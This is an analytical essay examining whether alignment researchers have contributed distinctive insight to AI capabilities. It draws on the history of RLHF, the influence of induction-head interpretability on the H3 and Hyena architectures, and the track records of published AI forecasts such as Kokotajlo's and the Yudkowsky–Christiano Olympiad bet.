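In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier of AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. RLHF is central to his account of each lab.

In 2021, Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him, partly because a model that could look things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF, and OpenAI removed the unreliable browsing.

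DeepMind's leaders had expected AGI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, did much to change this when he moved to DeepMind. He and Jack Rae started work on Gopher in 2020, and Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recalled that he had thought it wouldn't work "because just using RL seemed too easy", but he came to believe that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

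Anthropic's first paper was about building a general-purpose language assistant for studying alignment. The company then trained one with RLHF, and later replaced part of the human feedback with AI feedback. Ngo credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, but finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly.

This history makes it less certain that others would soon have used RLHF. If Christiano's team hadn't done it, the obvious candidates were at DeepMind and Anthropic, and they were also working on it as alignment research. Hassabis's doubts are also striking, since he led one of the world's strongest reinforcement learning groups. But mainstream researchers had less reason to develop RLHF while alignment researchers were already doing it, so their absence from this history is only weak evidence that they couldn't have developed it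 themselves.

Several people who replied to Ngo thought that commercial pressure would have produced much the same result. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check), wrote that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment problems, so it's basically inevitable that progress on alignment will help sell AI. He added that researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety can move into this kind of applied alignment work. Another person replied that a company can't deploy a model it can't align, which gives it a strong reason to solve the problem.

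RLHF was valuable because customers wanted models that did what they asked, so companies would have looked for a solution anyway. This is a persuasive objection to the idea that RLHF depended on alignment researchers. When Marks asked Ngo for a more careful analysis of how much good the alignment work had done, Ngo answered that this would require judging counterfactuals that he didn't think anyone could judge reliably. So his history is much better evidence of who did the work than of what would have happened without them.

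### RLHF and the four tests

The idea of learning from human ratings and rankings was older than the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They described a long line of research on it, and said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with much simpler problems. The 2017 team's main contribution was to make the method work cheaply with deep learning. They estimated that, for an Atari game, the compute cost about $25 and five hours of human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

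Alignment researchers weren't the only people who applied human feedback to language either. Ouyang and colleagues list work on translation from 2016 and on dialogue from 2019. They also list a 2019 paper by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who were mostly at universities, on summarizing text with a reward learned from human judgements. OpenAI published its first paper on language models and human preferences that year. Still, OpenAI's alignment team seems to have been the first to use the method to make a large model follow all kinds of instructions.

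There is much better evidence that RLHF came from alignment thinking than that scaling laws or chain-of-thought prompting did. Christiano had worked on alignment since 2013. The introduction to the 2017 paper cites recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match our values, and presents being able to communicate goals to them as a step towards addressing those concerns. The paper came out five years before ChatGPT, so nobody invented this motive afterwards. But the introduction also gives an ordinary reason for the work, which is that many useful tasks have no clear reward and machine learning would be more widely useful if it could handle them. Earlier researchers had arrived at human feedback for similar reasons.

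Ngo doubts that alignment theory shaped much of what the labs did with RLHF. In *What just happened?* he notes that Christiano's theoretical work relied on the safety of AI that imitates people, yet the papers on language models all added RLHF because it performed better. He sees very little difference between those papers and what a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done. This seems too strong as an argument that RLHF didn't originate in concern about alignment, because people with that concern can still make practical choices. But it does suggest that a capabilities researcher could have done the same work without the theory.

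The hardest question is how soon someone would have done so. Before 2020 there was no model like GPT-3 to train, and by 2021 other groups were already working on the same problem. Two of them had built large datasets, FLAN and T0, by rewriting existing language tasks as instructions. When Ouyang's team trained GPT-3 on each dataset, raters preferred InstructGPT to the results 78 and 79 percent of the time. The alternatives were clearly worse, but they show that mainstream researchers had noticed the problem. With papers on human feedback already in print and customers complaining, it probably would have taken a year or two to find RLHF or something nearly as good, and it is hard to believe it would have taken ten. A year or two is still a real lead, and longer than many capability ideas have.

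RLHF mattered a great deal to products. Ngo calls ChatGPT's launch one of the events that accelerated AI most, and the companies that followed OpenAI used RLHF too. But ChatGPT also depended on a stronger language model and a format that anyone could understand. Irving recalled that OpenAI's researchers struggled for a while to make language models follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Marks thinks intelligence is still by far the main factor in competition between AI companies, and alignment is secondary.

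### Ideas, position or ability?

Safety-minded researchers helped develop scaling laws, GPT-3, Gopher, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. That is an impressive record for a small group, but it has at least three possible explanations. Their alignment ideas may have been useful. They may have taken AGI seriously early and so joined the labs that were about to build it. Or they may just have been very capable, as Chan suggested in the 2024 dispute about publishing.

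If alignment ideas were the main cause of RLHF's success, the more distinctive ones should have succeeded too. Alignment researchers saw RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious methods for supervising AI. One was amplification, Christiano's proposal for breaking hard questions into easier ones. Another was debate, in which two AI systems would argue in front of a human judge. A third was recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, this next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on it, neither of which went very far. RLHF, the part of the programme that succeeded commercially, also had the most precedent in mainstream research.

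If alignment researchers have special insight, those outside the labs should also have had useful ideas. Jan Kulveit of ACS, an alignment research group in Prague, said in reply to Ngo that his colleagues had several at a retreat in early 2023. They discussed the need to give language models a scratchpad, the value of building software around them, and why they would be weak agents. The group wrote nothing about these ideas because they seemed like obvious ways to advance capabilities. We can't check how detailed the ideas were. But Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting was a year old by then, and OpenAI's researchers had already connected a model to a web browser, so others had at least begun work on two of the three.

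If the advantage came instead from taking AGI seriously, people who expected AGI but had little interest in alignment should have done just as well, and safety-minded people should have contributed as much through ordinary engineering and strategy as through alignment research. Both are true of the early language models, as GPT-1 and the scaling-law paper show. Irving's influence at DeepMind also came partly from where he had worked. According to a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving knew that OpenAI had already developed unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he could urge them to catch up. An equally senior capabilities researcher from OpenAI could have done the same.

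In the 2024 dispute, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that RLHF was a good example of safety research helping capabilities, and he pointed to Christiano's defence. But he thought it plausible that people interested in safety had substantially sped up AI by "just directly doing capabilities research for various reasons". If he is right, safety-minded people did influence AI progress, but we can learn little from this about the value of thinking about alignment.

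Ability is the hardest of the three explanations to rule out. If ability is the explanation, these researchers would also have done well on problems unrelated to AGI, and equally able colleagues with no interest in alignment would have contributed as much. If Chan is right that they are probably no more able than the rest of the staff at the leading labs, ability can explain why the labs hired so many of them, but not why they would stand out there.

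A better test would compare safety and capabilities researchers at the same lab who had similar experience and access to compute, and count the important ideas each group produced. There seems to be no such study, and it would be hard to do because researchers move between teams and a project like WebGPT could belong to either group.

The available evidence suggests that safety researchers contributed to capabilities mostly because they worked at the labs. Many of the contributions in Ngo's history required a job at a lab and a belief that language models were worth scaling, but no theory of alignment. RLHF is the main exception. Christiano was an alignment theorist before he joined OpenAI, and he worked on learning from human preferences because he wanted people to be able to tell an AI what they valued. It was a good idea, and the labs probably made useful chatbots sooner because he and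 others pursued it. Concern about alignment also had a less direct effect on capabilities, since it was one of the reasons people like Amodei and Irving gave for building larger language models.

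## Has interpretability given model designers ideas they lacked?

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. The influence of safety researchers' ideas is easier to separate from the influence of their position at the labs here than in RLHF. In March 2022 Anthropic published a discovery about how transformers use earlier text. By December a mostly Stanford group that wanted faster language models had used that discovery to design a different kind of network.

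### A circuit that copies

Transformers relate tokens to one another through attention. For each token, an attention head compares that token with the earlier ones and takes information from those that match best. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose that the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit works like this:

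1. The first head has already added to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" carries a trace of "cat".
2. At the final "cat", the second head looks for a token that carries this trace, and finds "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat", which makes the model more likely to write it next.

Olsson and colleagues call the second one an induction head. The rule works even for random tokens, so it doesn't depend only on training text in which cats often sit.

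"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads were behind most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text in front of it without further training. In all 34 transformers studied, the heads appeared during training just as in-context learning sharply improved. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to that time as well. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

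Later evidence supports them, at least for somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all induction heads in several models. Those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but still beat chance.

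### H3 and Hyena

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in attention, so long texts take a lot of computation. A state space model needs much less for long texts because it keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as it processes the text. In 2022, however, such models still predicted language less well than transformers did.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason by giving small models two artificial tasks. One was the induction task itself. The other was associative recall, in which a model might read

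a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

and have to answer 2, because 2 came after the earlier a. State space models did badly enough for Fu and colleagues to conclude that they lacked two abilities: remembering what followed a particular token, and comparing tokens from different parts of a text. They designed a layer called H3 to provide both. It computes three signals from each token, K, V and Q, and combines them:

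output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

When the layer reads the 2, its short memory still holds the a. The first multiplication lets the 2 into the long memory because it came after an a. When a appears again, the second multiplication lets the 2 out. The short memory connects each token with the one before it, as the first head does in Anthropic's circuit.

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

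| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

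H3 almost matched the transformer, and the hybrid with two attention layers surprised its designers by doing better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, an older design that did worst on both artificial tasks, was nearly as good as the H3 hybrid when it was also given two attention layers. Presumably the attention layers handled recall. So in a hybrid, using the layer inspired by induction heads instead of the older design improved perplexity by only 0.2 points.

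The H3 hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. Another group had already trained GPT-Neo, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), three of whom had worked on H3, removed attention altogether in *Hyena Hierarchy*. Their 355-million-parameter model nearly matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) with almost 20 percent less training compute. Their layer ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimized version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000.

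Poli and colleagues also noticed, to their surprise, that the designs that did best on a set of artificial tasks did best on the Pile too. This finding may have been more useful than either architecture, because it meant a designer could learn something about a new layer from a tiny two-layer model before paying for a real training run.

Both papers cite Anthropic's work. Poli and colleagues describe their tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", citing Olsson's paper among others. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson's paper for the claim that such tasks account for most in-context learning. But they credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and say that linear attention loosely inspired H3. Linear attention is an existing method that replaces attention's growing record of the text with a running total.

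### Are such layers in leading models?

Several large models now replace most of their full-attention layers with layers that need less memory and computation. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three out of four layers use a kind of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. This mainly shrinks the cache, the record of earlier tokens that full attention requires. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 needs about 25 percent of the cache of a model that uses full attention throughout.

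The savings can look much larger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, of which 69 are linear. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that at one million tokens it needs about 24 gibibytes of cache where a conventional design would need about 2.5 tebibytes, or 107 times as much. This estimate depends on assumptions about dimensions that Moonshot hasn't published. Having fewer full-attention layers also accounts for only a small part of it:

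93 ÷ 24 ≈ 3.9

The rest comes from compressing the cache in the remaining 24 layers, which has nothing to do with recall tasks. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for another model, Ring-2.5-1T, where lower-memory layers reduce the cache by a factor of about 8 and compression reduces it by another factor of 4.5.

These hybrids aren't universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that saves memory by compressing its attention cache and by limiting some attention to nearby tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't say whether they use anything similar.

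The current hybrids may also owe little to induction heads. Gated DeltaNet looks up what its memory already holds for a token and writes only the correction. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) traces it through earlier work on this rule to linear attention in 2020, and doesn't mention H3 in that history. In Qwen3.5 the layer also includes a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it and so resembles H3's short memory. But *Primer* (2021), which describes a search for more efficient transformers, reported that short convolutions in the attention layers improved language models before Anthropic had published anything about induction heads.

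The diagnosis of poor recall has lasted better than the design. *Zoology* (2023) studied recall in efficient language models and cites H3, Hyena and Olsson's paper. *KVBuffer* (2026) still lists poor retrieval from long texts as a weakness of plain linear attention, and says that hybrids keep some full attention because it retrieves well. Interpretability may have helped researchers decide what to test.

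Model designers chose the details by testing. For Qwen3.5, *What Broke & Why* reports that using equal numbers of linear-attention and full-attention layers wasted memory, while using seven linear layers for each full layer hurt recall. Three teams independently settled on three linear layers for each full one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with a variant in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points, so the developers adopted the variant.

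### How distinctive was the insight?

Anthropic's researchers found the circuit first, while doing alignment research. They wrote at the start of their paper that understanding a model's internal structure might help people address safety problems and anticipate new ones. However, they didn't turn the discovery into a better architecture, at least not publicly. Fu's group did that without having to think about alignment, and all it needed from the alignment community was a published paper.

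H3 is good evidence that alignment research can help capabilities by accident, but only weak evidence that alignment researchers understand capabilities better than others. Taking a network apart to see how it works is also very different from reasoning about agents and their goals. Someone who only wanted faster models could have done the same research.

Others would probably have found the weakness in recall within a year or two. The associative recall test was six years old, linear attention was two years old, and state space models clearly lagged behind at language. H3 appeared only nine months after Olsson's paper, which suggests that its designers were already working on the problem and found the paper useful.

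The insight seems only modestly important so far. Layers that need less compute matter a great deal to companies that want models to read very long texts, but H3 and Hyena didn't replace attention, and the hybrids that companies now use also draw on several other earlier designs. Chan, who had discussed H3 with other alignment researchers soon after it appeared, didn't think it should change anyone's mind much. He said that earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, and that as far as he knew, none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

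### Should successful interpretability stay private?

In 2023 Soares warned that interpretability research might have to become secret if it went well. He supported the research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that a field good enough to make a real difference to alignment would find serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe. He thought researchers would need to start keeping their work private before then, though he accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. He wanted them to form a network across organizations in which they could share results freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

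In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, described three ways the research could help capabilities. It could directly produce a better method, but they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. It could motivate other people's capabilities work. Induction heads had motivated two papers, apparently H3 and Hyena, as their authors confirmed. It could also provide tools for quickly checking whether a change to a model had worked.

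Overall, they thought most capability advances had come from a mixture of high-level insight and trial and error, without detailed understanding of networks. This didn't entirely reassure them, since interpretability might have contributed little because it was still too weak to be useful for anything, and better tools would probably help both alignment and capabilities. They suggested showing potentially dangerous results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

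The alignment researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to Olsson's paper, gave induction heads as an example of the direct effects on capabilities that worried him. He still opposed general secrecy, because he thought alignment needed a large and thriving interpretability field. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques that make networks more interpretable also make them perform worse. Another respondent thought proper alignment would require enough understanding to write by hand a program about as good as GPT-2. Anyone who understood models that well could very likely improve them massively.

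Some influence from interpretability would be hard to detect through citations. In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant argued that Olah's explanations of neural networks, which are widely used in teaching, probably make people better engineers. Another replied that good engineers would mostly recommend material on topics such as debugging and software libraries, and offered to bet on it. If the first participant is right, interpretability has helped capabilities, but explaining something clearly isn't the same as knowing something other researchers don't.

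### If experiments become too expensive

Habryka and others give a different reason to expect more from interpretability. As models grow, each experiment costs more, so researchers can't try as many changes. They may then turn to sources of ideas they used to ignore, and an explanation of how models work would be an obvious one.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes researchers must experiment on full-sized models. AliceAI's developers chose a layer for an 80-billion-parameter model by testing much smaller ones, and scaling laws help companies predict the results of large runs from small ones. Theory becomes more valuable mainly where small experiments mislead, and interpretability could help there by identifying which skills to measure in them. Hyena's designers, for example, used interpretability so that trial and error took less compute.

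Often, though, engineers find a practice before researchers find the explanation that would suggest it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time a simplified transformer needs to learn an induction head grows with the square of the text's length. A developer might conclude that training should begin with short texts, but developers commonly do this already because short texts cost less to train on.

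There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which interpretability measurably made a frontier model more capable. Amodei wrote in an essay on interpretability that the effort to understand AI lags behind AI as a whole, which would explain why there are so few results. But a lab that used interpretability to improve its best model would have commercial reasons not to publish that. We would therefore learn less from the public record about a success inside Anthropic than about H3, which university researchers published in full.

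## Do alignment researchers foresee capabilities better than others?

Alignment researchers would have special insight if they regularly knew what AI would be able to do before other researchers did, even if they never improved a model. But you can forecast a capability correctly without knowing how to produce it. In 2021, for example, you could have expected language models to solve harder problems by reasoning step by step and still had no idea which problems to train them on or what to reward. The fairest evidence comes from forecasts that people published at the time.

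### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best record. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes AI might bring, he posted *What 2026 looks like*, a story covering each year from 2022 to 2026. He imagined 2022 in detail, assumed it had happened, asked what would follow in 2023, and so on. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

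Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* stayed surprisingly close to what happened. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised the story almost as highly but listed several misses.

| What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
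|---|---|
| 2022–23: Companies turn language models into chatbots, and hype grows | Right |
| 2023: Revenue covers training costs within about a year | Roughly right |
| 2024: The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US restricted exports in 2022 |
| 2024: Nobody trains much bigger models, and the chip shortage eases | Some companies trained bigger models, and the shortage got worse |
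| 2024: Models that write notes to themselves often drift into gibberish | Too pessimistic: OpenAI released o1 that year |
| 2024–26: AI propaganda helps split the internet into rival territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025: AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | An AI did this in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| 2025: Companies make models run longer before answering, not just bigger | Right |
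| 2026: AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |

Kokotajlo's correct predictions are impressive because he made them more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He told Collier that he had simply looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. He reasoned that if a model predicts text well, you can train it to write text, which gives you a chatbot. Next you can have it write a lot of text to reach a better answer, and after that you can have several models check each other's work. He extrapolated the growth of models from work by Ajeya Cotra, and thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

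His groups of cooperating models, which he called "bureaucracies", resemble Christiano's amplification proposal, so alignment research may have helped him think of them. But GPT-3's users had already been getting it to reason in steps for a year, and some of the story may have been the common view among the few people who followed language models closely in 2021.

Kokotajlo wrongly expected companies to build agents by combining language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s. In his version of 2025, developers build a Diplomacy website so that their AI can practise against large numbers of people. Real companies had their models practise on mathematics, programming and web research instead. He told Collier that his version was "totally wrong".

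The story also stops before its most important prediction. Kokotajlo later commented that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. His median date when he wrote the story was about 2029. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was decades away had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. If 2027 turns out quite differently from this draft, he will have been right about chatbots and agents but wrong about what they lead to.

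### A wager between two alignment researchers

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for a disagreement about AI that events would soon settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. In his early 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

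Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. People had argued about whether the AI had to exist before the contest, as Christiano had specified for the bet in comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano confirmed.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much this should count. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability:

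0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

If you trusted the two men equally before, you could now give Yudkowsky's judgement twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI had won, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only

0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.10

One bet is weak evidence. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to change your mind less than this, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. He described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

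Yudkowsky and Christiano are both alignment researchers, so one alignment researcher was going to lose either way. It would be more useful to know what mainstream researchers expected. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning agreed with Yudkowsky and would put the probability even higher than 16 percent. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but the comment made him uneasy, and he said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian view. If the commenter was right, Yudkowsky's winning view was also the mainstream one.

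Neither of them predicted how the AI would do it. Much of the discussion was about which problems a specialized program could solve by brute calculation. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, quotes OpenAI's announcement that its system was a language model and "not a specific formal math system", and that it used new research techniques. Yudkowsky's 16 percent forecast wouldn't have helped anyone discover those techniques.

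### Experts against superforecasters

A much larger group answered nearly the same question in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Their estimates for Olympiad gold by 2025 were lower than Yudkowsky's:

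| Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% |

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the first 38 questions with known answers. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that language models also did much better than expected on three tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading. Experts had given these results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, and superforecasters 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. Across these tests and the Olympiad, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

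The experts foresaw AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though still not well. But they also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts may have been more hopeful about technology in general, which helped their forecasts on AI but hurt them elsewhere. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

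We also can't learn much about alignment researchers in particular from the tournament, because its experts came from several fields concerned with threats to humanity, and the published comparison doesn't separate people who work on alignment from the other experts. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, had suggested why extending trends might work. Nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but longer-term progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular, and anyone willing to trust a trend line can use that regularity to forecast.

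### Short-range forecasts and AI 2027

People worried about AI did fairly well in a survey that asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025, which the website AI Digest ran mostly among its own followers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of the 421 respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents' median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual best score was 40.7. They overestimated progress in programming (they forecast 88 percent, and the result was 80.9) and underestimated it in cybersecurity (they forecast 62, and the result was 82).

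The respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected AGI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so predicting next year's models correctly doesn't seem to depend much on believing that AGI is close.

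The survey had no comparison group of mainstream researchers. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review from outside the alignment community, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as fully correct. But those predictions covered different questions from the survey's, so we can't tell who predicts better.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They made many numerical predictions, and ten months later they graded the ones for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities they tracked changed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

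AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also put one company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but its authors later estimated the real lead at 2 months at most.

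The overall grade depends on how you average. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75 percent, but seven of them are about compute, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category. In a later reply to readers, it said its low grade on how much AI speeds up AI research was arguably too harsh. It had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, which made the later figure look further behind.

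The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and with slower growth in compute and staff, the rapid advance to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In November 2026 it moved its forecast earlier in an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though nobody can check that forecast yet.

### Forecasts that count against the claim

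Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the survey about 2025, but her best-known long-range forecast had a serious error. In 2020 she estimated when companies would be able to afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and Alexander put the real figure at 200 percent. Over five years, these rates give

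1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 and 3^5 = 243

Cotra relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She had said she was least sure of this part of her estimate, but it was far too low, and algorithms improve through capability insights. If people who think about alignment have an unusual feel for such insights, they should be good at judging how quickly new ones arrive.

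MIRI's record is harder to score because its leaders made few predictions that anyone could check. Christiano looked for short-term outcomes that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but the two couldn't find a clear disagreement. Yudkowsky did list some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view of AI than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. These disagreements may not be settled for decades, if ever.

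Yudkowsky has admitted that he was wrong about whether neural networks would scale, the most important technical question of the period. In essays from 2008, he criticized people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because brains are made of neurons. That argument was weak, but the networks worked anyway. In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought the approach would go, and that he had been wrong about what happens when people keep adding layers to transformers.

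MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent is weaker evidence of a bad forecast, because MIRI might have pursued one even if it expected neural networks to succeed. Yudkowsky also took very powerful AI seriously when few computer scientists did. But someone who expects AGI and doubts the method that is getting closest to it is little help to a company that wants to build it.

### Which forecasters do we remember?

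Kokotajlo anticipated that people would point to his mistakes, and he challenged them to produce a more accurate story from 2021 with just as much detail. That's fair to him, but hardly anyone wrote such a story, so there is little to compare his with. The small number of stories also makes luck a less convincing explanation of his success. If hundreds of people had written one, a few would have come close by luck, and those would be the ones we still read. But the alignment community has made a great many forecasts of other kinds, and we hear most about the ones that turned out right.

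Access to a lab may partly explain some of the other cases. Amodei foresaw much of what scaling would achieve, but he worked at companies that could test it. Kokotajlo and Branwen used public information. Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI and said what he learned there had changed his expectations less than public news had.

Inside access doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this as wrong, because leading Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It treats his prediction of AGI by 2027 as unresolved.

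Kokotajlo told Collier that the "sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" by AI progress. He cited Shane Legg, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s and then co-founded DeepMind to build it. He also said that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now.

### Could a company have used these forecasts?

People who worry about advanced AI seem to have expected faster progress than most, and on AI this has usually made their forecasts more accurate. That is real foresight, and Kokotajlo did much more than extrapolate a trend. When GPT-3 could barely hold a conversation, he described a sequence of products in roughly the right order.

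An engineer would have learned less from Kokotajlo's story. In its section on 2022, people dream of an assistant that searches the internet, compares a few prices and buys a USB stick. OpenAI was already working on WebGPT, a model that searches the web, in 2021, and it released GSM8K, a set of math word problems, two months after Kokotajlo posted the story. He might have persuaded a doubtful executive to invest more in long reasoning, but he also predicted that models' notes to themselves would disappoint in 2024 and that training much bigger models wouldn't be worthwhile.

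## Do frontier labs already have the ideas an outsider could offer?

The shopping assistant in Kokotajlo's story resembled a project already under way at OpenAI. Many people who doubt that alignment researchers have special insight think this is typical. They think somebody at a frontier lab has probably already had any idea an outsider might offer, and may have tried it and found that it doesn't work.

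Leo Gao and Lawrence Chan took this side in the 2024 dispute about publishing. Gao, the commenter leogao who valued knowing which ideas are correct, told Leake that she was severely underestimating how hard it is to find an idea that helps capabilities a lot. He wrote that most machine-learning papers make no progress and don't bring AGI closer. Chan doubted that alignment researchers were more able than the labs' staff. A participant who endorsed Gao's reply said that outsiders tend to overrate how novel their ideas are because the labs are ahead and secretive.

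This participant also thought safety researchers are much closer to the frontier of their own subfields. That fits the history of RLHF, where alignment researchers contributed most to capabilities by working on a problem in their own field.

The labs could be far ahead and still overlook something important. Even if they are only a little ahead, outsiders might have few useful ideas because such ideas are rare.

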